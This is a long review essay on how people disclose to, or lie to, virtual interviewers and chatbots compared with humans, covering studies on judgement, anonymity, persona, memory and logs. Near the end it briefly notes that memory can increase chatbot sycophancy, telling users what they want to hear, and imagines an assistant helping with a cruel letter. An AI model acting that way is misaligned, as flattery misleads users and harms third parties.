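Pickard, Roster and Chen compared human and virtual interviewers in 2016. According to Lucas and colleagues' summary, people were more comfortable disclosing to the virtual interviewer than to the human one. But how comfortable people feel does not always match how much they disclose, and it did not with the emergency-department kiosk.

Two of the same researchers, Pickard and Roster (2020), later measured disclosure itself in *Using computer automated systems*. They randomly assigned 158 students to answer open-ended sensitive questions from a human interviewer, an animated character or a recorded voice with no face, and measured disclosure using the students' own ratings and scores from trained judges. Students disclosed most to the faceless voice, while the character and the human interviewer did not differ significantly. Pickard and Roster suggest that the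 mere presence of a human face, even a drawn one, can inhibit people. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), an overview of research on conversational software, cites a similar finding by Pickard and colleagues that people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer.

This could fit with the Ellie experiment, in which everyone saw the same face and only their beliefs differed, if people relax when they think nobody is listening but tense up a little when they see a face. The effect of a face may also change as people get used to it. Gratch and colleagues cite a dissertation by Vardoulakis in which patients' answers became more socially desirable over time with a virtual human and less so with a text-based system. Most people type to assistants, so the faceless voice and the text system are probably better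 guides to how people treat them than Ellie.

### Typing to a chatbot

People sometimes cite a 2018 chatbot experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner as evidence that a machine is as good a confidant as a person. *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on the ethics of companion chatbots, reports that 98 people used an online chat platform, and that those who disclosed to a chatbot gained as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits as those who disclosed to a person. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. The finding concerns the effects of disclosure, so it leaves open whether these people would have been equally willing to tell a chatbot or a person something they had never told anyone.

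Croes, Antheunis and colleagues looked more directly at what people disclosed in *Digital Confessions* (2024). They assigned 286 people to a chatbot or a human partner who showed either a little empathy or a lot. People who talked to the chatbot feared judgement less, much as in the Ellie experiment, but they did not rate their own disclosures as any more intimate. They also trusted their partner less than people who talked to a human did, which may have cancelled out the benefit of fearing judgement less. How anonymous people felt was the only factor that directly affected intimacy.

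This is the best reason not to treat reduced fear as evidence of greater candour. But the measure was weak because people judged the intimacy of their own disclosures. Someone who admitted to an affair and someone who admitted to hating their job could both call the conversation very intimate.

More recent experiments suggest that believing a listener is human can make people more open. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people disclosed more personal information to a chatbot when they thought it was a person, and also found the conversation more emotionally supportive. This seems to contradict the Ellie experiment, where people were more open when they thought no human was involved.

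The most likely explanation is that "human" meant something different in each experiment. Participants who were told that a person was operating Ellie thought somebody was listening, but they were still talking to a cartoon that spoke recorded lines. Those who thought the chatbot was human believed that somebody was reading their messages and answering them. A human listener can judge people but can also care about them, and which matters more may depend on what they are disclosing. A lonely person describing a bad week has little to fear from judgement and much to gain from sympathy. Somebody admitting that he stole from his mother may have more to fear from judgement than to gain from sympathy, but neither experiment tested that.

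Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, also found that the label mattered. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Feeling close to someone often makes it easier to tell them a secret, but doesn't mean a person will do so. Users of ChatGPT or Claude generally know that they are talking to an AI, so the results for openly labelled AI apply to them.

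Researchers have also asked people what they would be willing to tell a chatbot. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) had 1,388 Dutch adults imagine consulting one about conditions ranging from anaemia to an eating disorder. Their average willingness to share personal information was 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. Whether the condition was sensitive made no significant difference. By contrast, when the 216 participants in *Tapping into Key Drivers* imagined giving health information to ChatGPT, they were more willing if they had to reveal little than if they had to reveal a lot.

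Neither study included a human listener for comparison, so a score of 2.61 does not show that people would rather tell a doctor. Only 57 per cent of the Dutch sample said they had ever used an AI chatbot, and those who had were more willing to share information with one. People also predict their own behaviour badly, so a woman who says in a survey that she would never share such things with a chatbot may still do so at night when nobody else is awake.

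### Symptoms are not crimes

None of these experiments counted how often people admitted to harming someone else. They measured symptoms, feelings, comfort or how intimate a conversation seemed. According to Abrams, Ellie did ask, "What's something you feel guilty about?", but a truthful answer could have been anything from a forgotten birthday to an assault. The researchers' measures of fear, self-flattery, sadness and openness do not distinguish between the two. The standard version of the impression management scale includes statements about obeying the law and never taking other people's things, but participants completed the scale after the interview, and Gratch and colleagues reported only total scores.

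*Chatting about the unaccepted* (2024) tested whether a chatbot was better than a web survey at getting people to admit which news sources they used, including "alternative" ones that other people disapprove of. People might well be embarrassed to admit using these sources, but they would not expect legal trouble.

Lucas and colleagues nevertheless suggest that friendly virtual interviewers could encourage people to disclose illegal acts, and give sexual assault as an example. Their evidence is about the disclosure of three PTSD symptoms. It might extend to victims of assault, who can stay silent for much the same reasons as a soldier with nightmares, including shame and fear for their careers. It is much harder to extend to offenders. Even with a sympathetic interviewer like Ellie, a soldier who admits to shooting a prisoner may go to prison, whereas admitting to nightmares may lead to treatment.

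Researchers may have avoided the subject for practical reasons. To test whether people confess more to a chatbot than to a person, researchers would have to invite confessions to both and promise to keep them confidential. If a participant then described abusing a child who was still in danger, the researchers might have to break that promise. If they warned participants of this beforehand, those with the most to confess would probably say less.

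## Why would a nonhuman listener change what people say?

Without experiments on confession, the best way to predict what people will admit to an assistant is to work out why they speak more freely to machines. Researchers have proposed at least six reasons. People may fear judgement less, feel anonymous, believe that machines are discreet, want to avoid burdening anyone, have no relationship to damage, or treat the machine as a diary. Several can apply at once. A man who tells an assistant that he secretly reads his wife's messages may be avoiding his sister's disapproval and sparing his best friend an awkward secret, and he may also feel anonymous.

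The reasons are still worth separating because each would stop applying under different conditions. If the man confides because he feels anonymous, an account in his full name should make him more careful. If he mainly wants to avoid disapproval, his name should matter less than whether anybody seems to be listening.

### Disapproval and anonymity

Fear of judgement is the best-supported explanation. People in the Ellie experiment were less afraid when they believed that no person was listening. Anonymity cannot explain this difference, because both groups were promised the same anonymity.

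To test anonymity separately, researchers would have to keep the listener the same and change only whether the listener knows the speaker's name. A telephone helpline comes close to this, because the volunteer may disapprove of callers but can't identify them. *Self-Disclosure to AI* (2024) argues that anonymity makes people feel less accountable, so they disclose more, sometimes more than they meant to. The results so far conflict. Feeling anonymous mattered in *Digital Confessions*, but an anonymised form made little difference to the National Guard members, perhaps because they did not feel anonymous.

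### The belief that machines are discreet

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more neutral, secure or discreet than people. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested its effect in 2019 by asking 160 people to book a flight through either a human or a machine chat agent. The agent found a flight and asked for credit card details, and participants said whether they intended to provide them, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. People who believed strongly in the heuristic were more willing to give their details to the machine. The type of agent made no difference for people who did not believe in it.

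A credit card number is a useful test because people are not ashamed of having one. Fear of judgement therefore cannot explain why they would rather give it to a machine, so trust in machines must be part of the reason. But Sundar and Kim measured this trust and did not change it, so people who trusted machines more may have differed in other ways, such as how often they shopped online. Participants also did not have to give a real card number.

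Sundar suggested that people may think machines don't gossip or have unlawful designs on their information, and warned that the people who run the machines might. Users may well be right that software won't despise them, but it is riskier to rely on the heuristic that their words are safer with software than with a person, because they are guessing how a company stores and uses those words.

### Burdens, relationships and diaries

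People may also keep quiet for the listener's sake. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 62.4 per cent said they had turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person, and 17.8 per cent gave this as their most important reason. Worry about judgement or misunderstanding ranked second on both measures. Only 40.1 per cent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many of the others were presumably keeping things from people they trusted.

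Social desirability bias could have affected the survey's own results, because participants chose their reasons from a list and "I didn't want to worry anyone" is more flattering than "I was ashamed". The survey asked about distress, whereas a confession of wrongdoing burdens a listener differently. A friend who hears about a hit-and-run has to live with that knowledge and decide whether to call the police.

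The fear of burdening a listener is easy to confuse with the fear of damaging a relationship. One participant thought that other people would expect them to be useful in return for emotional support, which is a worry about what they would owe later in the relationship. Comparing human listeners could help separate the two fears. A stranger on a train has no friendship with the speaker, but a terrible story may still upset them. A counsellor has chosen to hear such stories for a living, so a client would probably worry less about being a burden.

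People may have other reasons to avoid a counsellor. About one in five of those surveyed were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being admitted to hospital because there would be nobody to watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. A kinder or less judgemental counsellor would not have solved that problem.

The diary explanation is that people are mostly writing for themselves. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* quotes someone who used a chatbot with no memory between sessions and "felt like I was just journaling with helpful prompts". This may explain why some users disclose, but others apparently want a response. Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025), in *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?*, cite research in which people disclosed more to an empathetic AI than to a factual one. If people were writing only for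 themselves, it should not matter how sympathetic the replies were.

### When people treat a computer as company

Most of these explanations assume that people treat computers differently from other people. Nass and Moon (2000) argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people often treat the two much the same. They reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and reciprocated when a computer helped them. They called this behaviour mindless, meaning that people follow social habits without considering whether they make sense. In their view, people were neither mistaking computers for humans nor deliberately playing along.

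This approach is called "Computers Are Social Actors". Nass et al., in a paper on whether people treat computers as teammates, give politeness as an example. People tend to rate a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asks them to than when they give their ratings somewhere else, which makes their answers slightly less candid. Someone who hides a low opinion of a computer from it might also hide a bad habit, so fear of judgement could return even when no person is listening.

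Some experiments support this prediction. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which people cheated less with a robot or a digital avatar present than when alone, provided it signalled that it was aware of the situation. The effect held even when the robot or avatar could not intervene. The finding that students disclosed more to a faceless voice than to an animated character also fits.

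These results and the Ellie experiment could both be right if how much people disclose depends on whether the listener, human or not, seems to notice what they say. A web form accepts every answer in silence, but an assistant that replies "That must have frightened her" seems to have noticed, and it may make a user feel judged even if he knows it is software.

### A simple model of disclosure

Chiang and colleagues suggest understanding disclosure to machines through social exchange theory, which holds that people weigh expected rewards against potential costs. The rewards of disclosing might be relief or practical advice, and the costs might include embarrassment and a bad opinion. For wrongdoing, it helps to separate the cost of judgement from the cost of consequences, meaning what other people do with the information, such as dismissing or arresting the speaker. A person then discloses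 when:

expected benefit > (chance of judgement × cost of judgement) + (chance of consequences × cost of consequences)

Suppose a shop assistant has been taking cash from the till and wants advice on how to stop and pay it back. The numbers here are invented and the units arbitrary. He values a friend's advice at 10 and an AI assistant's at 8. A friend's bad opinion would harm him by 30, and losing his job and facing prosecution would harm him by 100.

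| Listener | Benefit | Expected cost of judgement | Expected cost of consequences | Total cost | Does he disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 10 | 50% × 30 = 15 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 20 | No |
| AI assistant, same chance of consequences | 8 | 5% × 30 = 1.5 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| AI assistant, double the chance of consequences | 8 | 5% × 30 = 1.5 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 11.5 | No |

Telling an AI assistant about wrongdoing removes nine-tenths of the harm of being judged, but does not by itself reduce the harm from practical consequences. It may make those consequences more likely, because a friend would only remember what the person said, while a company may hold the exact words, with a date and an account attached.

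The shop assistant can act only on his own estimate of the chance of consequences, which may be wrong. If he puts it at 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, he expects a total harm of only 2.5 and confesses when he would have done better to keep quiet. Such mistakes matter more for a crime than for an embarrassing symptom because the possible consequences are worse. If the worst consequence were a harm of only 5, the same mistake would hardly change the total.

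Most of the proposed causes fit the formula. Anonymity lowers, or seems to lower, the chances of both judgement and consequences. The machine heuristic mainly lowers people's estimate of the chance of consequences, and treating the chatbot as a diary brings the chance of judgement close to zero. Judgement hurts more when it comes from a wife than from a stranger, so the formula also accounts for much of the damage to relationships. Burden fits less well because the friend is the one harmed, and the formula would need another term for how much the speaker cares about that.

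The formula also makes people seem more calculating than they are. If Nass and Moon are right, people often follow social habits without weighing anything, and a user who mentions a theft in passing may be doing the same. The formula is more useful for predicting how many people will disclose under different conditions than for explaining one person's decision.

### Lying to a machine for money

The formula leaves out the option of lying. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) found that people lied more to machines than to other people when they could earn money by lying, so machines don't simply make people more honest.

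In one experiment, students in Zurich were asked to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each toss could earn them 2 Swiss francs, depending on whether it came up heads or tails, for a maximum of 20 francs. Nobody could prove that any particular student had lied. One group reported to an experimenter in a Skype voice call without video, and another typed their results to an experimenter in a chat. A third group called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices, and a fourth filled in a web form.

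Maréchal and colleagues could not tell which individuals had cheated, but they could estimate each group's cheating rate. Out of 100 fair tosses, about 50 should win money. If students report 62 wins, they must have misreported about 12 of the 50 losing tosses, a cheating rate of 24 per cent. The estimated rate was 7.6 per cent in calls to a person, 11.8 per cent in chats with a person, 20.2 per cent with the recorded voice and 23.4 per cent on the web form.

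In a summary, the University of Michigan School of Information combines these figures and says that 9 per cent of participants cheated with a person and 22 per cent with a machine. Those percentages match the estimated share of losing tosses that students misreported, not the share of students who cheated. A few students who lied about every losing toss could produce the same rate as a larger number who each lied about one.

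The design rules out several explanations. Students lied more on the typed form than in the typed chat, and more to the recorded voice than in the live call, so typing was not the cause. The experimenters knew every student's name, so anonymity was not the cause either. Punishment was impossible in all four conditions, and cautious students did not behave noticeably differently from risk-takers, as they probably would have if they had feared getting caught.

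The remaining explanation is that students wanted to look honest. Eight or more wins look suspicious, because an honest student gets that many only 5.5 per cent of the time. When reporting to a person, 8.4 per cent of students claimed at least eight wins, compared with 20.9 per cent when reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which look like ordinary luck, were about equally common with both. With a human listener, students seem to have held back mainly from lies that would have looked suspicious.

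Students who reported to a machine knew that human experimenters would still see the results and pay them. Having a person there at the moment of reporting seems to have restrained the others. If assistants work the same way, a user may feel unjudged while typing even if he knows that an employee could read his words the next day.

In a second experiment, 380 new participants reported ten tosses on a web form and then chose whether to report another ten on a form or in a call. The group split almost evenly, but people were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed. Some people who claimed many wins were honest and lucky, so the preference among those who cheated may be stronger.

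These experiments predate today's assistants, and the machines in them could not hold a conversation. In *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) had people report a private random draw to a chatbot or a person. Signs that the partner was an active agent made people more honest with a human, but not with a chatbot. However, people were as honest on a standard web form as in a chat with a human, which conflicts with the Zurich results. Machines do not always encourage lying, and researchers have not explained why a form encouraged it in one experiment but not in the other.

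The risk of punishment matters too. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* tested whether people cheat more when a machine, rather than a human, might check their reports and penalise lies. People cheated about as much with either when the rules for checking were clear, but more with the machine when the rules were ambiguous. People who know their chance of being punished may care less about who is listening, while those who are unsure may make hopeful guesses about the machine.

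### Guilt or judgement?

Some researchers emphasize conscience more than reputation. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in four studies that people were more inclined to behave unethically when dealing with AI or robots because they expected to feel less guilty. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the effect. The researchers also ruled out the explanation that people thought the machine less warm, less competent or less able to catch them.

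People can feel guilty even when they are alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* suggests that people see dealings with an AI as an exchange, more like a purchase than a friendship, and so do not think that behaving badly lets anyone down. This explains why people might lie to a machine more easily, but not why they would also tell it more of the truth. A weaker fear of judgement could explain both.

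In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026) tested fear of judgement more directly. In one experiment, 128 people imagined that an online shop had mistakenly given them an extra £200 discount, through either an employee called Alex or a chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, their intention to keep the money averaged 5.41 with the chatbot and 4.74 with Alex. Participants felt less judged by the chatbot, which statistically accounted for the difference. A later experiment found that the effect of feeling less judged was strongest among people who cared less about being moral and thought the company would not find out.

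Feeling less judged may be only part of the explanation, because a customer might wonder what would happen to a human employee but need not worry about a chatbot's job. Espartel and colleagues say they ruled out guilt, but the only rival explanations they tested were a sense of entitlement and excuses that make bad behaviour seem acceptable. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* did find that such excuses played a role, and that people behaved worse towards an AI presented as a servant than towards one presented as a partner.

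In their last experiment, Espartel and colleagues asked some participants to write about a time when they had worried that someone thought badly of them. This did not make them feel any more judged by the chatbot. Participants also chose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, and the chatbot made no significant difference to their choice. All these people were imagining a shop, so the Zurich students' behavior is better evidence of what people do with real money.

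### Why the same machine can get confessions and lies

Fear of judgement discourages people from saying things that would make them look bad, whether true or false. A man with a drug habit tells an interviewer he has never used heroin but admits it to a computer. A student who won five times is reluctant to claim nine wins because the claim would look suspicious. When the fear weakens, both the admission and the lie become easier.

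The earlier formula also works for lies if we count the money as the benefit. A student with five wins can earn 8 francs more by claiming nine. Suppose looking like a cheat would feel as bad to him as losing 20 francs. If he thinks a listening experimenter has a 50 per cent chance of suspecting him, the expected loss is 10 francs, so he tells the truth. If a web form lowers that chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2 francs, so he lies.

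Survey respondents rarely gain anything by inventing an admission, but users of an assistant often want something from it. A user who admits taking money from his mother and asks only how to tell her has little reason to make it up. But if he denies taking it and wants help writing an indignant letter to his brother, he has a reason to lie, because he gets a better letter if the assistant believes him.

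A stated purpose may also be less reliable when people give it to an assistant, because someone who would be too embarrassed to lie to a person may be quite willing to lie to a machine. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant how to get into a locked phone, and all say the phone is their own, but 50 have somebody else's. The statement doesn't help the assistant distinguish honest users from dishonest ones, because both make it, and 5 per cent of the people making it are lying. At a repair shop, embarrassment might keep 30 of those 50 from trying. The shop would then hear the same statement from 970 people, of whom 20, or about 2 per cent, would be lying.

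Most people in both groups still tell the truth. Even on the web form in Zurich, students honestly reported more than three-quarters of their losing tosses, although lying was safe and paid in cash. Students overstated their luck by small, believable amounts to both people and machines, and plausible statements are hard to check in any setting. Users may also invent confessions, perhaps to write a story or see how the assistant reacts.

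One message can contain both an admission and a claim that helps the speaker. If a user types "I hit him, but he hit me first" and asks whether that was wrong, the admission counts against the user and the excuse may soften the answer, so the assistant has more reason to believe the admission than the excuse.

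## How do an assistant's persona and memory change what people tell it?

People tend to say more to a machine that seems friendly, and give more detail to one that remembers them. It is less clear that either makes them more willing to admit something shameful. A friendly assistant can make people feel welcome, but as it becomes more like a person, users might also expect it to disapprove. Memory has a similar drawback, because an assistant that remembers to ask about a user's bad knee could also bring up the money he took from his mother.

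### A computer that goes first

People often match each other's disclosures. If a colleague mentions that she failed her driving test three times, it becomes easier to admit that you failed it twice. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that this kind of reciprocity and the order of the questions both affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer.

A computer might tell a user that it sometimes crashes for no obvious reason, then ask what he dislikes about himself. The remark gives him no reason to trust the computer, so if he answers more openly after hearing it, he is probably following a social habit, as Nass and Moon would predict.

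In some experiments, people disclosed more to a machine that disclosed to them, though this effect could fade as the novelty wears off. For *I Hear You, I Feel You* (2020), Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues spent several weeks testing a chatbot that shared its own feelings. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* lists their experiment and Moon's among those that found the effect.

Park, Park and Seo, in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, describe a chatbot that tells students about its own worries before asking about theirs, and compare it with one that asked the same questions but shared nothing. Stress levels estimated from the conversations were within one point of those from a standard questionnaire 94% of the time for the chatbot that shared its worries and 86% for the other. *How self disclosing chatbots influence student engagement* (2025) also reported more engagement and deeper reflection.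 Agreement with the questionnaire is a weak check, though, because a student who hid stress from both the chatbot and the questionnaire would count as a match. Stress over exams is also fairly easy to admit.

This technique would be hard to use honestly to encourage people to disclose wrongdoing. The student chatbot took no exams, so someone had to make up its worries about them. An assistant that encouraged a confession by describing a theft of its own would be lying, and might make stealing seem normal.

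### Being listened to

In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) varied how a robot behaved while people talked to it. Sixty people each answered nine questions, from whether they would like to be famous to what their most terrible memory was. For a third of them, the robot only asked the questions. For another third, it also made brief remarks such as "oh no" or "oh wow" while they spoke. For the rest, it made these remarks and then responded sympathetically to each answer, paraphrasing it.

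People who got the sympathetic responses felt more listened to, rating the robot's attention at 3.4 out of 4, compared with 2.45 for the robot that only asked questions. They also talked more, with a median of about 626 utterances against 249. Some of the extra utterances may have been replies that disclosed nothing, such as "yes, exactly" when the robot rephrased a person's story.

The depth of their answers is a better measure of candour. Tran and colleagues had a language model rate how much information, thought and feeling each answer contained, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of two people. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups. The researchers also tested for a steady rise from the least attentive robot to the most attentive, and found one for information and feeling that only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.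 These results are thin evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that people disclosed most to the most attentive robot.

### When the listener seems too human

Some responsive machines have made people more guarded. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues in which chatbots made small talk and then asked everyone the same health questions. People disclosed less to the chatbots whose small-talk replies were more relevant to what they had just said. This fits the idea that people hold back from a listener that seems to notice what they say.

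Cox and colleagues also cite a study by Ng and colleagues in which people were more willing to share information with a plain, factual financial chatbot than with a humanlike one. But in another study they cite, by Tsai and colleagues, people were more likely to disclose embarrassing sexual behaviour to a human than to a chatbot, which suggests that humanness doesn't always make people cautious.

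Designers often make assistants both warm and humanlike, so the two qualities are easy to confuse. But an assistant can answer kindly without a face, a first name or an invented personal history. Users can hope to gain more from disclosing to a kind assistant, but they are more likely to feel judged when it seems that a person is listening.

Under the earlier formula, the same persona could encourage one user to disclose and deter another. Suppose a more humanlike assistant raises the value of its advice from 8 to 10, because it is more comforting, but also raises the chance of judgement from 5 to 20 per cent. For the shop assistant who took cash from the till, the expected harm from judgement rises from 1.5 to 6. With the unchanged 5 for possible consequences, the total is 11, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so he no longer confesses. A student with exam stress might mind judgement only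 a tenth as much and have no consequences to fear. She gains 2 from the extra comfort and loses less than 0.5 from the higher chance of judgement, so she says more.

These numbers are invented, but they fit the broad pattern of the experiments. Warmth worked best when people were sharing worries and everyday feelings, and a humanlike persona caused the most trouble when they had something embarrassing to report. None of the experiments asked people about harm they had done to someone else.

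### Who confides in an AI companion

AI companions are warmer and more humanlike than most assistants. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and collected chat histories from 237 of them.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to disclose personal matters to the characters, but the link was weak. Social circle size, age, gender and relationship status together accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in willingness to disclose.

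In the chat histories, 18 per cent of the conversations in which people revealed the most involved suicidal thoughts, and about the same share involved substance use. But 31 per cent of all sessions included role-play about illicit or taboo subjects, so a user who types that he has poisoned his business partner may well be playing a character. Counting admissions in the transcripts would therefore greatly overstate real wrongdoing.

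About 12 per cent of those surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, and they reported lower well-being than the others. Within this group, people who were more willing to disclose reported lower well-being than those who were less willing. Each increase of one standard deviation in disclosure was associated with a drop of 0.30 in well-being, compared with a rise of 0.08 for everyone else. This result is based on about 130 people. Zhang and colleagues also used a broader definition of companionship, based on how people described their favourite chatbot, which covered about half the sample. Under that definition, the relationship between disclosure and well-being no longer differed significantly between the two groups.

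Zhang and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so even a firm link between confiding in a companion and unhappiness would not show that confiding makes people unhappy. Unhappy people may have more to confide and fewer people to tell. Something else could also cause both. For example, a man whose marriage ends may lose friends, feel miserable and start talking to a chatbot every evening. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow people over time or randomly assign some of them to use a companion.

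### Conversation, memory and logs

An assistant can use what someone said earlier in a conversation because the software gives the model the earlier messages along with each new one. This lets the model work out who "he" refers to in a new message, for example. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so developers who want it to remember months of conversation usually give it a summary.

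CareCall, a South Korean service that phones people who live alone, keeps a memory of its calls with each person. After each call, a language model writes short notes on five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places the person visits. The software adds these notes to the existing ones and removes any that are out of date. Before the next call, it gives the saved notes to the model, which may then ask, "How is your leg feeling?"

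The company's logs are separate from these notes, so an employee may still be able to read a conversation that the assistant has forgotten.

A chatbot can tell people it won't remember them while a record of the conversation is still kept. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which 127 people talked to a chatbot on two days. Half talked to a "friendly stranger" that said it would not remember them, and half to a "friendly companion" that said it would. The researchers logged every message from both groups to fix faults and count words, although they did not read what people had written.

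The promise to forget did help people whose first conversation was about loneliness. They rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. When people started with books, music and cooking and talked about loneliness the next day, the difference in comfort disappeared, and they enjoyed talking to the companion more. Whichever topic came first, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how honest they said they had been or how much they wrote.

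Most people probably start using an assistant for tasks like finding a recipe or writing an email, so they resemble those who began with books and music. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which users began to share personal worries with chatbots only after building trust over time. By then, an assistant with memory may already have a record of a user's job, town and family.

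### Calls that remembered

*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compares 676 calls that CareCall made to 81 people before it had saved memory with 576 calls it made to 66 people once it did. People gave details about their health problems in 59 per cent of the calls with memory and 27 per cent of those without.

People were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The groups lived in different districts, and the calls with memory came about six months later, around the time ChatGPT was released. Jo and colleagues left 27 people out of the memory group because CareCall had never brought up anything they had said before. Some of them had presumably told it very little, so excluding them made the group look more forthcoming. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the memory group's figure would have been about 42 per cent even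 if those 27 had answered as many calls as the others and never given any details.

Much of the difference probably came from better questions. Without memory, CareCall kept asking a man with chronic leg pain after back surgery whether he had any discomfort. He kept answering that his back and legs hurt, but he wasn't necessarily hiding anything. With memory, CareCall asked another man about his insomnia, and he explained that he had taken sleeping pills for over 30 years because of a past injury.

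One case looks more like growing trust. In his fourth call, a man angrily compared CareCall to an answering machine. In the sixth it asked about his back pain, and by the ninth he was telling it that he took psychiatric medication. But memory made others more careful. Another man, who had high blood pressure, disliked the idea of CareCall remembering his condition, so he usually just said he was "doing alright".

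### Reminding people what they said

Cox and colleagues (2023) had 169 people discuss flossing with a chatbot once a week for three weeks. One version quoted what people had written the week before, another paraphrased it, and a third referred to it only in general terms. People found the first two more intelligent and more engaged in the conversation. The version that quoted them also made them more concerned that it was collecting too much information about them. This was the only clear difference among six statements of privacy concern, and on average people disagreed with all six.

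All three versions stored people's answers, so quoting those answers did not give the researchers any more data, but it did make the storage harder to ignore. One participant recalled realising that "they record everything" but decided that it hardly mattered for dental hygiene, though it might have mattered more to her if she had written about hitting her son.

The reminders could also be embarrassing. One participant who never flossed felt awkward when the chatbot mentioned it the following week. Another, whose chatbot did not quote her, felt guilty about flossing only once a week and considered lying, but decided not to. The three groups wrote about the same amount, so these feelings did not noticeably shorten their answers.

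Memory could still discourage a more serious admission, because the user risks feeling judged every time it comes up again. The shop assistant in the earlier example has a 5 per cent chance of feeling judged in any one conversation. If the theft could come up in ten conversations, the chance that he feels judged at least once is about 40 per cent. The expected harm from feeling judged then rises from 1.5 to 12, which is more than the 8 he hoped to gain from the advice.

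### A threat in March, remembered in September

Memory can also reveal danger that no single message shows. OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message that seems harmless on its own may be part of a more worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. The company said it had made ChatGPT better at recognising warning signs in long conversations, and that its human reviewers consider patterns over time when they assess a flagged account.

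OpenAI did not say whether it finds patterns across conversations through saved memory, logs or both. A user who turns memory off may assume that nobody can connect his conversations, but a company that keeps logs under his account still could.

Imagine a man who discovers that his brother has emptied their father's savings account. That night he types "I'm going to break his legs" and talks to the assistant for an hour until he calms down. The assistant saves a note that the user has threatened to break his brother's legs.

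In September, he asks how to find out where someone has moved. People ask this for many ordinary reasons, such as sending a wedding invitation, so without the note the assistant would probably just help. With the note, it can ask who he is looking for, which could protect his brother if the brother moved to get away from him. Neither message alone would have given the assistant much reason to ask.

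Now suppose he asks instead for help with a speech for his brother's wedding. The note wouldn't help, and mentioning it would be insulting. The brothers may have made up in April, but the man had no reason to tell the assistant. CareCall could delete a note about someone's leg pain when they said the treatment was over, but few people report that they are no longer furious. The note also leaves out the hour he spent calming down, and a careless summary could even record a joke as a threat.

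If the assistant reminds him of the threat, he may keep quiet the next time he is angry, even if he is serious that time. The assistant would lose the chance to calm him down. Memory can also make an assistant too sympathetic. *Remembering Is Not Enough* cites studies that found an increase in sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After six months of hearing only one side of the quarrel, an assistant might help the man write a cruel letter that it would have questioned in March.

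A better note would include the date, why he was angry and that he calmed down. The assistant could also disregard the threat unless a new request was related to it. But the relation is not always obvious. The request for an address seems relevant only to an assistant that is already considering the threat. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) addresses the general question of when and how AI companions should use what they remember.

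The man might prefer to delete the threat himself. What this achieves depends on which record he deletes and on the company's rules.

| What he deletes | What the assistant loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The saved note | The summary of his threat | The March conversation and the company's logs |
| The March conversation | His exact words and the hour that followed | The saved note and the company's logs |
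| Both | Everything it had about the threat | The company's logs, and anything the company has already passed on |

Deleting only the conversation could leave him worse off, because the assistant would keep the note about the threat but lose the messages that show him calming down.

The deletion itself is weak evidence of whether he is dangerous, because a man ashamed of an outburst would want to get rid of it, and so would a man planning an attack. If the company treated deletion as suspicious, it would mostly penalise people who were embarrassed.

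Jo and colleagues worried that if CareCall's users could delete their history, officials who monitored the calls might miss someone who needed medical help. In that case, the user who deletes the record may go without help, but deleting a record of a threat may leave another person unprotected, who probably never knew the record existed.

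## Who do users think can read their words, and who can?

The man who threatened his brother may have thought that only the assistant would read his words. The company's staff might also read them, the police could get them with a warrant, and his brother's lawyer could ask for them if the two went to court over their father's savings. Perceived privacy, meaning what users believe about who can read or use their words, may not match who actually can. Experiments from before today's assistants suggest that even the look of a web page can affect it.

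### A cartoon devil and a university crest

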